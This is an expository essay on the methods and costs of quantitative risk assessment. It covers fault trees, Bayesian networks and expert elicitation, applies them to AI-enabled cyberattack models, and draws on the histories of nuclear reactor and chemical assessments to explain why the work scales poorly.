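# Why quantitative risk assessment is hard to scale, and the methods proposed to make it cheaper

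## What a quantitative risk assessment consists of

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how often a harm will occur and how large it will be, in numbers with stated uncertainty. Its best-known early use was a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Engineers, insurers and regulators have since applied it to spacecraft, chemical plants and floods, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems. Critics object that each hazard takes too much expert time for the method to cover more than a few.

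### Three questions and a leaking tank

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted this definition. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, a specific chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. If scenario *s*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ and consequence *x*ᵢ, the risk is the set of all the triplets {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}. A hazard is only the source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much larger in a rowboat than on a liner.

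An invented example shows the arithmetic. A tank of solvent leaks 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. When it leaks, the detector fails to notice with probability 0.1. An unnoticed leak catches fire with probability 0.2, and a fire costs $5 million. The frequency of fires is then

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year,

or one in 5,000 years, and the expected loss is 0.0002 × $5 million = $1,000 a year.

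Many engineers would stop there, because a common definition equates risk with probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this definition before the wider one. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading, because a spill that costs $1,000 every year has the same expected loss as the fire, yet an owner can budget for the spill and may be ruined by the fire. They preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence, and to report a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

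### From hazards to a model

A quantitative risk assessment starts with a list of hazards, and the analyst writes scenarios for each one. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the process for a nuclear plant. Analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They identify events that could set off a sequence leading to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they look for the combinations of further failures that would complete the sequence, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in the same outcome.

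No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of the 1975 reactor study had already pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by proposing an extra category for everything the analyst has not thought of. They argued that there is always some evidence about the frequency of this category, because nothing in it has happened yet. This is a fair point, but the evidence is weak for rare accidents, where it matters most. If an unforeseen accident occurs once in 1,000 years on average, an operator has a 96% chance of seeing none in 40 years.

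The analyst then arranges the scenarios in a model. The three most common kinds of model differ mainly in their direction of analysis and in how they treat shared causes.

An event tree starts with one initiating event and follows it forward in time, splitting at each point where something may succeed or fail. The tree for the tank has three outcomes: the detector catches the leak (0.009 times a year), the detector misses it but nothing ignites (0.0008), or the detector misses it and the solvent burns (0.0002). The three frequencies add up to the original 0.01, a useful check that no branch is missing.

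To build a fault tree, the analyst puts one undesired event at the top and works backward to the faults that would cause it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text, builds trees from two basic gates. At an AND gate, the upper event occurs only if every event below it occurs. For example, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. At an OR gate, one event is enough, as when a valve is shut because of broken hardware, an operator's mistake or a test. For independent events, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it, and the probability at an OR gate is close to their sum if they are small.

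The tank's detection figure could come from a fault tree. Suppose the main sensor misses a leak with probability 0.3, the backup misses it with probability 0.2, and the operator overlooks the alarm with probability 0.04. Both sensors miss the leak with probability 0.06. Detection fails if both sensors miss the leak or the operator overlooks the alarm, which gives a total probability of about 0.1. Analysts often use the two kinds of tree together, with a fault tree supplying the probability at each fork of an event tree.

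The figure of 0.06 holds only if the sensors fail independently, and a single power cut could silence both. A Bayesian network is a way to represent such shared causes. It is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, in which each variable has a probability given the variables that feed into it. Say that maintenance of the tank is lax in one year out of five. In lax years it leaks 0.03 times a year and detection fails with probability 0.3; in the other years the figures are 0.005 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.1. But leaks now bunch in the years when detection is worst, and undetected leaks come to

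(0.2 × 0.03 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.005 × 0.05) = 0.002 a year,

twice what the averages alone imply. The expected loss doubles to $2,000. The analyst can also reason in the other direction: given an undetected leak, the probability that it fell in a lax year is 0.0018 ÷ 0.002, or 90%.

Models of AI misuse have much the same structure as the tank example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack scenario with four kinds of parameter (a number that a risk model needs): the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. The analyst first estimates the parameters for attackers with little or no help from AI, and then estimates the uplift, which is the change in a parameter when an AI system helps the attacker.

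Dependence between parameters is also a problem in AI risk models. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Judging by the tank example, assuming independence can change the result by a factor of two or more.

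### Where the parameters come from

Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for parameters into three kinds: experiments, historical records and expert judgement.

The tank's owner could test the detector by staging small leaks and counting how many it catches. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. It is a less direct measurement because a benchmark score is evidence that a capability exists, but provides little evidence of how often anyone will use it or with what result.

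Analysts can estimate an event's frequency from records if the event is common enough. When local records are thin, they use generic data, which are values pooled from many similar cases. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to combine the two with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using new evidence. The pooled data give a starting estimate, which the analyst revises using the plant's own history. Suppose similar tanks have leaked once in 100 tank-years, and this tank has gone 20 years without a leak. If the analyst gives the pooled record the weight of 100 tank-years, the revised estimate is one leak in 120 tank-years, or about 0.0083 a year, which is less than a fifth below the pooled rate. Records for AI are poorer, because incident reports seldom contain enough detail to separate what the AI system contributed from what the people did.

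The remaining source of probability estimates is expert judgement. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) notes that in ecology, decisions often have to be made when data are missing or uninformative. Asking a specialist for a number is risky because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent, much-publicised failure. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining probability estimates from several experts. Three versions of it recur in the literature.

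In the Delphi method, experts estimate separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise, often over several rounds. This way, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. In the classic form, however, experts may drift towards the middle of the group without learning why the others disagreed.

The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates and adds a discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. A facilitator then shows the group its anonymous answers and leads a discussion, in which experts share evidence and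 often find that they had read the question differently. The experts then make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these arithmetically, so the experts don't have to agree. Murray and colleagues follow this protocol for their AI risk models.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert's answers. The experts also answer test questions from their own field to which the analyst already knows the answers. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and on how narrow their ranges are. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten gets a large weight, unless the ranges are too wide to be useful, while a badly overconfident expert may get no weight at all.

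The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. Imagine three people who put the probability that the tank's detector fails at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. A plain average gives 0.15 and an expected loss of $1,500 a year. If test questions earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined figure is 0.09 and the loss $900. (Cooke's method combines whole distributions, but the effect is the same in kind.)

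### Propagating uncertainty and reviewing the result

Disagreement that large is a reason to put a range into the model instead of a single number. In the simple tank example, without the maintenance variable, assume the detector's failure probability lies between 0.02 and 0.5. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the true figure is as likely to be below 0.1 as above it. The expected loss then ranges from $200 to $5,000 a year. The median is still $1,000, but the mean rises to about $1,490 because the high values are further from the median than the low ones. There is a 28% chance that the expected loss exceeds $2,000.

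This can change a decision. A safeguard that removes the whole risk and costs $1,200 a year seems not worth buying when the expected loss is estimated at $1,000 a year. It becomes worth buying when the owner acknowledges uncertainty about one parameter and the mean rises to $1,490, even though the tank itself hasn't changed.

A line of algebra is enough when only one parameter is uncertain. When dozens are, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each one, recomputes the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of outcomes. In Kaplan and Garrick's vocabulary, the number of fires per year is a frequency, which one could in principle measure by running the tank for long enough, and the 28% is a probability, meaning a degree of belief about that frequency.

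Uncertainty tends to grow as the model extends towards the final harm. The NRC distinguishes three levels of assessment for a reactor. Level 1 ends at damage to the core and has relatively small uncertainties. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material. Level 3 goes on to health effects and economic losses, and has the largest uncertainties because these depend on variable factors such as wind direction.

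Review is the last step, at least on the first pass. The event-tree procedure in Borrelli's *Risk Assessment* (2015) ends with judging whether each path is acceptable, recommending design changes where it is not, documenting the whole process and updating it as information arrives. A reviewer will want to know which parameters are the ones whose uncertainty most affects the result. In the tank model, doubling any of the four numbers doubles the expected loss, so the number with the widest range contributes the most uncertainty. If the leak rate is uncertain by a factor of two and the detector by a factor of 25, the reviewer should focus on the detector. A reviewer also has to look for scenarios the analyst left out, because calculations on the existing model will not reveal them.

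### Ratings and risk matrices

Much risk assessment does none of this. Paté-Cornell writes in a paper for the Hoover Institution that qualitative assessments generally produce adjectives, such as calling a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. A risk matrix puts such ratings on a grid, with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call the use of scored bands semi-quantitative in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They cite the UK's National Risk Register, where the government uses such bands to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

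Rating a risk takes far less work than modelling it, but it loses information. If the "unlikely" band on a matrix runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100 a year, the tank fire, at 0.0002, falls in the same box as an equally costly fire that is forty times as frequent, although their expected annual losses are $1,000 and $40,000. Ratings also can't be added up, so twenty scenarios rated "low" may or may not have a low total. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas flat losses would give people a reason to review a forecast of a tenfold rise.

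A quantitative risk assessment can still be wrong. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and that a quantitative estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. The advantage of a quantitative estimate is that other people can find which assumption was wrong.

### What critics mean by scale

The NRC has used these methods, which the nuclear industry calls probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), since the 1970s, and it concedes that "even the most basic PRA model requires a lot of effort." Vesely and colleagues advised in 1981 that analysts weigh the cost of a fault tree against the cost of the event it concerns. For one reactor or one tank farm, the assessment is often worth its cost. Critics are concerned with institutions that want more than this, and they use "scale" in three senses.

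Analysts can scale up a risk assessment in three ways. The first is to cover more hazards, such as every tank, pump and pipe on a site, or every dangerous capability of an AI system. The second is to include more scenarios for each hazard. This matters because omitted scenarios count as zero in the total, and Jackson and colleagues report the concern that many current AI risk models may therefore be lower bounds. The third is to update the assessment more often. A storage tank changes slowly, but the workshop participants thought that an AI risk model should be considered for revision whenever a markedly more capable system appears, investigators document a new kind of attack, or a core assumption fails.

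The critics claim, then, that expert labour grows with all three, and faster than institutions can pay for it. This could be false even though a single assessment is expensive, because analysts can re-use and refine an existing model to address many questions, as the NRC also notes. The cost of a second assessment depends on how many of the scenarios, model parts and parameters carry over from the first.

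## How the work multiplies with each hazard, scenario and parameter

When experts supply the parameters, the size of their task is a product of five numbers:

estimates = scenarios × parameters × conditions × experts × rounds.

A condition is a state of the world for which the experts must estimate the same parameter again. In AI risk models, the conditions are usually capability levels, because an attacker's chance of success depends on what the AI system can do.

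### Counting the estimates for one ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and put one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, to a panel of human experts. The model has ten parameters. For each one the team chose five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and asked what the parameter would be if that task were the hardest the attacker's AI system could solve. Each expert therefore owed 50 estimates per round. With nine experts and two rounds, the total is

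1 × 10 × 5 × 9 × 2 = 900.

Each estimate consists of the four numbers used in the IDEA protocol and a written reason, so the full set contains 3,600 numbers. Some of the second round takes less work because experts can keep their first answers. To limit the number of estimates, the team also left out any probability that was already 85% or higher without AI.

At 900 estimates per model, nine models would need 8,100. The team did not try to collect that many from people and used language models for the other eight. The nine are a small selection from the 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack that Murray and colleagues count in their methodology paper. Modelling all 560 would take 504,000 estimates.

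*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. If each estimate takes ten minutes and an hour costs $300, one expert's 100 estimates cost $5,000, the panel of nine costs $45,000, and nine such panels cost $405,000. The ten minutes is a guess, and the total leaves out the workshop, the facilitators and everyone who built the model.

The formula is linear in each factor, so twice as many scenarios need twice as many estimates, and an institution with twice the budget can pay for them. But institutions want to increase several factors at once. If they double the number of scenarios, double the parameters in each and repeat the exercise twice as often, the work grows eightfold.

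Analysts add parameters for good reasons: narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones, and a detailed model shows which step of an attack a defender should concentrate on. But splitting one step of the ransomware model into three adds two parameters, which require another 180 estimates. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that detail can also reduce accuracy. An expert who judges whether a hostile state will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often this happens. A model that lists the routes into the network will miss some, and experts who estimate the parts separately may each have a different attack in mind.

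For the cyber models, the team rejected attack trees, which map the possible routes through a particular network, partly because they might require an unmanageable number of estimates. The team instead used at most 14 broad steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This reduced the number of estimates but made them harder. For example, in the "lateral movement" step, an intruder spreads from one computer to others. This may happen several times in an attack, and is more likely to succeed once the intruder has found a method that works. The expert has to account for all of this in a single probability, so the number of estimates understates the work a coarse model requires.

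The number of conditions grows fastest. The ransomware model ties each parameter to one benchmark, although two might describe the relevant skills better. Using two benchmarks with five levels each would give 25 combinations of scores and raise the panel's 900 estimates to 4,500. A third benchmark would raise them to 22,500. An analyst can avoid asking about every combination by assuming a rule for how the scores combine, but someone then has to justify the rule.

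### Dependence between parameters

So far the count has assumed that experts can estimate each parameter on its own. If parameters influence one another, the analyst also needs to know how strongly each pair is connected. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* parameters, so five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45, as Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper. Asking nine experts about 45 pairs in two rounds would add 810 judgements to the ransomware study's 900, even if the strength of each connection were the same at every level of AI capability. The nine cyber models, with ten parameters each, have 90 parameters in total, which form 4,005 pairs.

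Pairs may not be enough either. A Bayesian network stores each variable's probabilities in a table, with one entry for each combination of values of its parents (the variables it directly depends on). In the tank example, detection failure had one yes/no parent, lax maintenance, so it needed two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.05. If it also depends on whether there is a power cut and whether the operator is untrained, it needs eight. In general, a yes/no variable with *k* yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities.

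| Number of parameters or parents | Pairs among them | Probabilities for one yes/no variable with that many yes/no parents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding when an AI system makes cyber risk intolerable, because they can combine many kinds of evidence. But adding evidence can make the probability tables much larger, since each variable needs probabilities for every combination of the factors it depends on. No panel will fill in 1,024 probabilities for one variable, and few of the combinations will ever have occurred often enough to provide data.

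Analysts can estimate fewer numbers by assuming a simpler structure. One common method gives each parent *j* a single probability, *p*ⱼ, that it would cause the event alone, and assumes that the causes act independently. The probability of the event is then one minus the product of (1 − *p*ⱼ) over the causes that are present. If a power cut alone would disable the detector with probability 0.1 and corrosion alone with probability 0.2, the two together disable it with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. With ten parents, this method requires ten numbers instead of 1,024. The assumption fails if the causes reinforce each other, for instance if corrosion does harm only when the power is off.

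The cyber models save work in a similar way. A complete description of ten steps that may each succeed or fail takes 1,023 probabilities. But an attack in these models succeeds only if every step does, so the team needed only ten numbers, the probability of each step succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. These numbers allow for dependence between the steps, provided that the experts really do assume the earlier steps succeeded when they give their estimates. The resulting network gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, but the team cannot use it to calculate other things, such as how much success at one step reveals about success at another.

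Between the main parts of the model, however, the team did assume independence. They did not measure whether the number of attackers rises with the probability of success, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. As in the tank example, multiplying the averages then gives too low a total. Suppose that an AI system will prove either very useful to criminals or nearly useless, with equal probability. If it is useful, 300 attackers make one attempt each and succeed 9% of the time. If it is useless, 100 attackers try and succeed 1% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is

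(0.5 × 300 × 0.09) + (0.5 × 100 × 0.01) = 14.

An analyst who assumes independence multiplies the average number of attackers, 200, by the average probability of success, 5%, and gets 10.

Assuming independence distorts the estimated chance of a disaster more than it distorts the average. In this example, the worst combination, many attackers with a high success rate, has a probability of one half, and assuming independence reduces it to one quarter. If ten parameters rise and fall together, the chance that all ten are high is still one half, but an analyst who treats them as independent will put it at one in 1,024.

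Two features of the cyber models recover some of the lost dependence between parameters without asking the experts more questions. Each benchmark informs several parameters, so a better score moves them together. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation also takes all its values from one expert, which preserves the tendency of pessimistic experts to give pessimistic estimates for every parameter.

Leaving out the remaining connections may also be reasonable. Jackson and colleagues note that modelling dependence explicitly can introduce quantities so uncertain that it defeats the purpose. If experts can only guess at 45 correlations, the analyst gains little by collecting the guesses. It takes less work to run the model twice, once with independent parameters and once with all of them moving together. If both runs support the same decision, the correlations don't matter for that decision.

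### Fixed and recurring costs

Some of the work doesn't have to be repeated for each hazard. The cyber team designed the procedure, wrote the simulation software and ranked the benchmark tasks by difficulty once, and all nine models use the results. An expert who stays for the next study also doesn't need to be taught again how to express beliefs as probabilities.

Other work has to be repeated for every scenario. For each model, the team needed baseline figures from before criminals made much use of AI, which they pieced together from news reports, government agencies, police forces, security companies and consultancies. The records are poor. Attackers seldom reveal their failures, companies keep quiet about breaches to protect their reputations, and published sources often give widely different values for the same statistic. Better data on one kind of attack, such as ransomware, would do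 little to improve a model of another, such as espionage.

Review also has to be repeated for each model. One specialist checked each baseline model, and the team ran a small trial to test whether such checks catch errors. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer had to assess, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and large errors are easier to spot than small ones. The team also worried that a reviewer who is given a finished model will stay close to its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would be more expensive.

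If the fixed cost is *F* and each hazard adds a recurring cost *c*, assessing *N* hazards costs an average of *F*/*N* + *c* per hazard. With *F* at $500,000 and *c* at $60,000, one assessment costs $560,000, ten cost $110,000 each, and a hundred cost $65,000 each. The average falls quickly at first and then hardly at all, because it can't go below $60,000. An institution with a handful of hazards therefore saves most by sharing methods and software, while one with hundreds has to reduce the recurring cost.

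### Why experts are scarce

A study with enough money may still not recruit enough experts. The cyber team approached 43 specialists with an established record in the field or experience of similar studies, and nine (21%) accepted. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, a practical guide, tells organisers to expect 35% to 75% of invitees to accept, which would have given the team 15 to 32 people. Gordon also says that most studies have panels of 15 to 35. At the cyber team's acceptance rate, a panel of 15 would have required about 72 invitations.

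A separate panel of nine for each of the nine models would require 81 experts and, at the same rate, 387 invitations. The alternative is to use one panel for all nine models. The methodology paper favours keeping the same panel within a single model, because experts answer better when they have already estimated the related parameters. But Murray and colleagues put the commitment at up to a month of part-time work per model, so nine models could occupy the same people, who also have other jobs, for most of a year.

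Few people are qualified to answer the questions. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given programming task is the hardest its AI system can solve. A good answer requires knowing how such groups work and where they usually fail, which people learn through years of investigating attacks. It also requires knowing what else an AI system can probably do if it can solve that task, which people learn by working with recent AI systems. Few jobs involve both kinds of work, and the overlap is probably smaller still in biology, which is further from AI than computer security is.

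Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates need people who understand both AI and the hazard. Practised forecasters might fill some of the gap, but it is unclear whether they can judge something as technical as one step of a cyberattack. In the ransomware study, forecasters chaired the discussion and left the estimates to the specialists. The shortage of people who know both subjects may ease, since a working understanding of AI is spreading through many professions. It will probably last longest for hazards with few specialists.

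### How long a study takes and how soon it ages

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. They cite the 2009 edition of the guide by Gordon, who co-wrote the first published Delphi study, in 1964. The guide draws on Gordon's experience of running such studies, so the figure is best read as a rule of thumb.

The steps Gordon describes make three or four months plausible. The organisers identify candidates and contact each one personally. They draft the questions, sometimes with a small advisory group, and test the questionnaire for ambiguities. Each round of replies then takes weeks, whether the questionnaire travels by post, fax or email, and between rounds the staff must condense the arguments for high and low answers. The organisers can expect only 40% to 75% of participants to respond. Much of the time is spent waiting, so an organiser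 with enough experts could run several studies at once.

The subject of a study may change before the study is finished. The ransomware model describes double extortion, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. Cl0p, a prominent group once known for this method, now increasingly relies on theft alone. When attackers change their methods like this, the scenario itself becomes outdated, and updating the estimates for its old steps isn't enough.

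AI capabilities change at least as quickly. Jackson and colleagues' paper on thresholds describes two cases that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, but still directed it closely. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If a panel had settled on its scenarios after the first case, they would have been out of date before the end of the year.

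The five capability levels in the ransomware study reduce the need to consult the experts again for each new AI system. The experts made a set of estimates for each level, including levels beyond any existing system, so an analyst can use a new system's benchmark score to look up the value. This required more work at the start. The estimates can be reused only until AI systems can solve the hardest task on the list, and they don't account for changes in what defenders do or how criminals make money.

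Lorenz and Fritz observe that when an assessment expires, there is rarely a budget to bring the panel back. Expiry also limits how many assessments an institution can maintain, however long it keeps working. A team that needs four months for each assessment, and whose results stay current for a year, can keep three up to date, but then all its effort goes into replacing them. If results stay current for only six months, the same team can't keep even two up to date.

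### What computing power can reduce

The calculation already takes little computing time. Ten thousand runs of a Monte Carlo simulation with ten parameters need 100,000 random draws, which an ordinary laptop produces in well under a second. Large Bayesian networks need more computation, and faster machines help with those. Once a model exists, recomputing the result after a parameter changes takes almost no time.

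In what Gordon calls a Real Time Delphi, participants don't have to wait for a round to close. They answer on a website, immediately see the current average and other people's reasons, and can revise their answers at any time. Organisers still have to find experts, and the experts still have to read the evidence and think about each question.

A faster computer can't recover data that nobody recorded, such as how many ransomware attacks failed last year. It also can't show how a hostile state's best hackers would perform with an AI system that does not yet exist. Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing people who have AI assistance with people who don't, but such trials are expensive, and no one can run a realistic trial with state intelligence services attacking their actual targets.

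Most of the recurring cost therefore comes from judgement, data collection and review, and more computing power doesn't reduce it as long as people do that work. A language model could answer the ransomware panel's 900 questions for very little money, but its output would replace the experts' judgement, so the saving is real only if the answers are accurate enough to use.

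## What happened when institutions tried to assess many hazards

Regulators have tried to assess large numbers of reactors, chemicals and computer systems, and the European Union now expects AI companies to do something similar for their models. Most of these efforts took longer than their sponsors hoped, partly because of the analysis itself. Reviewers, staff shortages and political disputes also caused delays, which cheaper estimates would do little to reduce.

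### Nuclear power

Engineers failed for years to quantify the risk of reactor accidents before they succeeded. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how General Electric, which ran plutonium reactors for the US government, began trying in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster from the small malfunctions that would lead to it. Within eight months the company realised that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff could not think of every path to failure, the failure data did not suit the method, and the statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year, a range too wide to be useful.

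The AEC tried again in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A reactor had thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling". The work took 60 people three years, used 70 person-years of labour and cost about $4 million, according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). The team modelled two reactors, one of each main American design, and used them to estimate the risk from the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980.

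At the Rasmussen study's rate of 35 person-years per reactor, separate studies of the 50 or so plants then operating would have taken 1,750 person-years and cost $100 million. This overstates what later studies would need, because Rasmussen's team was also working out the method.

The team circulated a draft in August 1974, about two years after it started. A task force of regulatory staff sent Rasmussen its comments that December, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1974). The final version came out in October 1975, more than a year after the draft. After a fire burned for seven hours at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, the team added an estimate of how likely such a fire is to damage the core.

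Even so, the NRC later decided that the study needed more review. A panel of seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis spent a year on it and reported in 1978. They praised the method but found that the team had understated the uncertainties and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. They also thought the executive summary claimed too much. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and called the original peer review inadequate.

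The study's technical findings held up better. Safety engineers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more. In March 1979 coolant escaped through a stuck valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The team had not foreseen the exact sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. The three-year analysis had also identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on this until 1988, thirteen years after the study was finished.

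The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The final report came out in December 1990, nearly four years after the first draft of February 1987, partly because critics objected to how the team had used expert judgement. According to the NRC's *Options for Proceeding with Future Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Activities*, the analysts considered one reactor at a time, only while it was running at power, and mostly accidents that began inside the plant. They partially analysed fires and earthquakes at two of the five plants and left out used fuel.

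NUREG-1150 made later assessments shorter. According to Borchardt (2011), then the NRC's executive director for operations, staff used its five studies to show that two simpler measures could stand in for the risk to public health. The frequency of core damage represents the risk of cancer, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material represents the risk of prompt death. The NRC can now compare a plant with limits on those two frequencies, so each decision doesn't require a Level 3 study, which extends the analysis to health effects and economic losses.

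By 2011 the NRC had not sponsored a Level 3 study for two decades. Its staff proposed a much wider one, covering every reactor, fuel pool and storage cask on a site, in every operating state and for every hazard except deliberate attack. Borchardt estimated that studying one site would take eight full-time staff for three years and $6 million in contracts. He recommended two years of preparatory research instead, because the agency had few qualified risk analysts and needed them elsewhere. For example, moving one full-time post and $400,000 out of reactor licensing would have meant about 25 fewer licensing actions a year.

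The Commission ordered the full study anyway, in September 2011. In *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-11-0089*, the agency's chairman agreed with a fellow commissioner that such a study is "the most complete representation of plant risk". Rich Correia, an NRC official, told the agency's advisory committee that the Commission had largely fixed the staffing, budget and four-year schedule. The NRC's *Full-Scope Site Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (2013) names the volunteer site as Vogtle, a Georgia plant that then had two operating reactors. One of the project's aims was to learn what such a study costs.

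The NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)* gives the dates on which the results appeared.

| Part of the assessment | Draft published | Years after the Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors at full power: failures and floods inside the plant | April 2022 | 11 |
| Reactors at full power: fires, earthquakes and high winds | August 2023 | 12 |
| Dry storage casks for used fuel | July 2024 | 13 |
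| Pools for used fuel | June 2025 | 14 |
| The whole site together | August 2025 | 14 |
| Reactors at low power or shut down | September 2025 | 14 |

It is hard to say how much of the fourteen years was spent on analysis. By May 2013 the project team had built and internally checked a preliminary model of failures and floods inside the plant, but the public draft came out almost nine years later. The dates don't show how much of that time went to improving the model, waiting for reviewers or lending analysts to other work. The agency's advisory committee had also recommended a longer schedule from the start, to spread the burden on staff. Review after publication is easier to measure. The NRC received comments on the low-power volume at the end of October 2025 and dated its response June 2026, seven months later.

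The delay made the results less useful. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 5*, describe the plant as it was in 2012, before it had the portable pumps and other backup equipment that American plants added after the Fukushima accident. They estimated the effect of that equipment in an extra analysis. They also warn that limited time, resources and plant information led the project to simplify some technical questions or not fully address them.

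These limits affected the whole-site assessment most. Two reactors and their fuel pools can fail in many combinations. If each reactor could release radioactive material in ten ways, the reactors alone would have 100 combinations. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, explain that the team had limited time and resources, so it worked through only one scenario, a large earthquake, with three kinds of reactor release. The eight combinations the team calculated have a total frequency of about three in 100 million per year of reactor operation. This is much lower than the frequency of accidents at one reactor, but it covers only one scenario, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from simultaneous accidents.

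### Chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a far longer list of hazards. Its inventory under the Toxic Substances Control Act contains more than 86,000 chemicals, about 42,000 of them in active commercial use. The agency also runs the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a database of toxicity values such as the daily dose a person could take for a lifetime without appreciable harm. An IRIS assessment is only part of a risk assessment, because it leaves out how much of the chemical people encounter.

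Even these partial assessments took years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2008 that IRIS covered about 540 chemicals. The EPA had 70 assessments under way but had finished only four in the previous two fiscal years. At that rate, finishing all 70 would have taken 35 years.

GAO attributed the delays mostly to institutional causes. The White House budget office had required two extra reviews involving other federal agencies, and EPA managers had held some assessments back to wait for new research. But delays also created more analysis. When an assessment sat in review long enough for new studies to come out, staff had to take them into account and send the assessment through review again. It is therefore difficult to separate the time spent on analysis from the time spent waiting.

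Formaldehyde is an extreme case. In 2010 the EPA published a draft assessment of the risks of inhaling it, and in 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called for substantial changes. The EPA later suspended the assessment, resumed it in 2021 and published the final version in August 2024.

Another National Research Council committee attributed more of the problem to how assessments were designed. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), it agreed that risk assessment had become bogged down, with some assessments taking more than ten years. It thought agencies should first identify the decision an assessment was meant to inform. Otherwise, assessors cannot tell how much detail is enough and may spend years on an uncertainty that would not change the decision.

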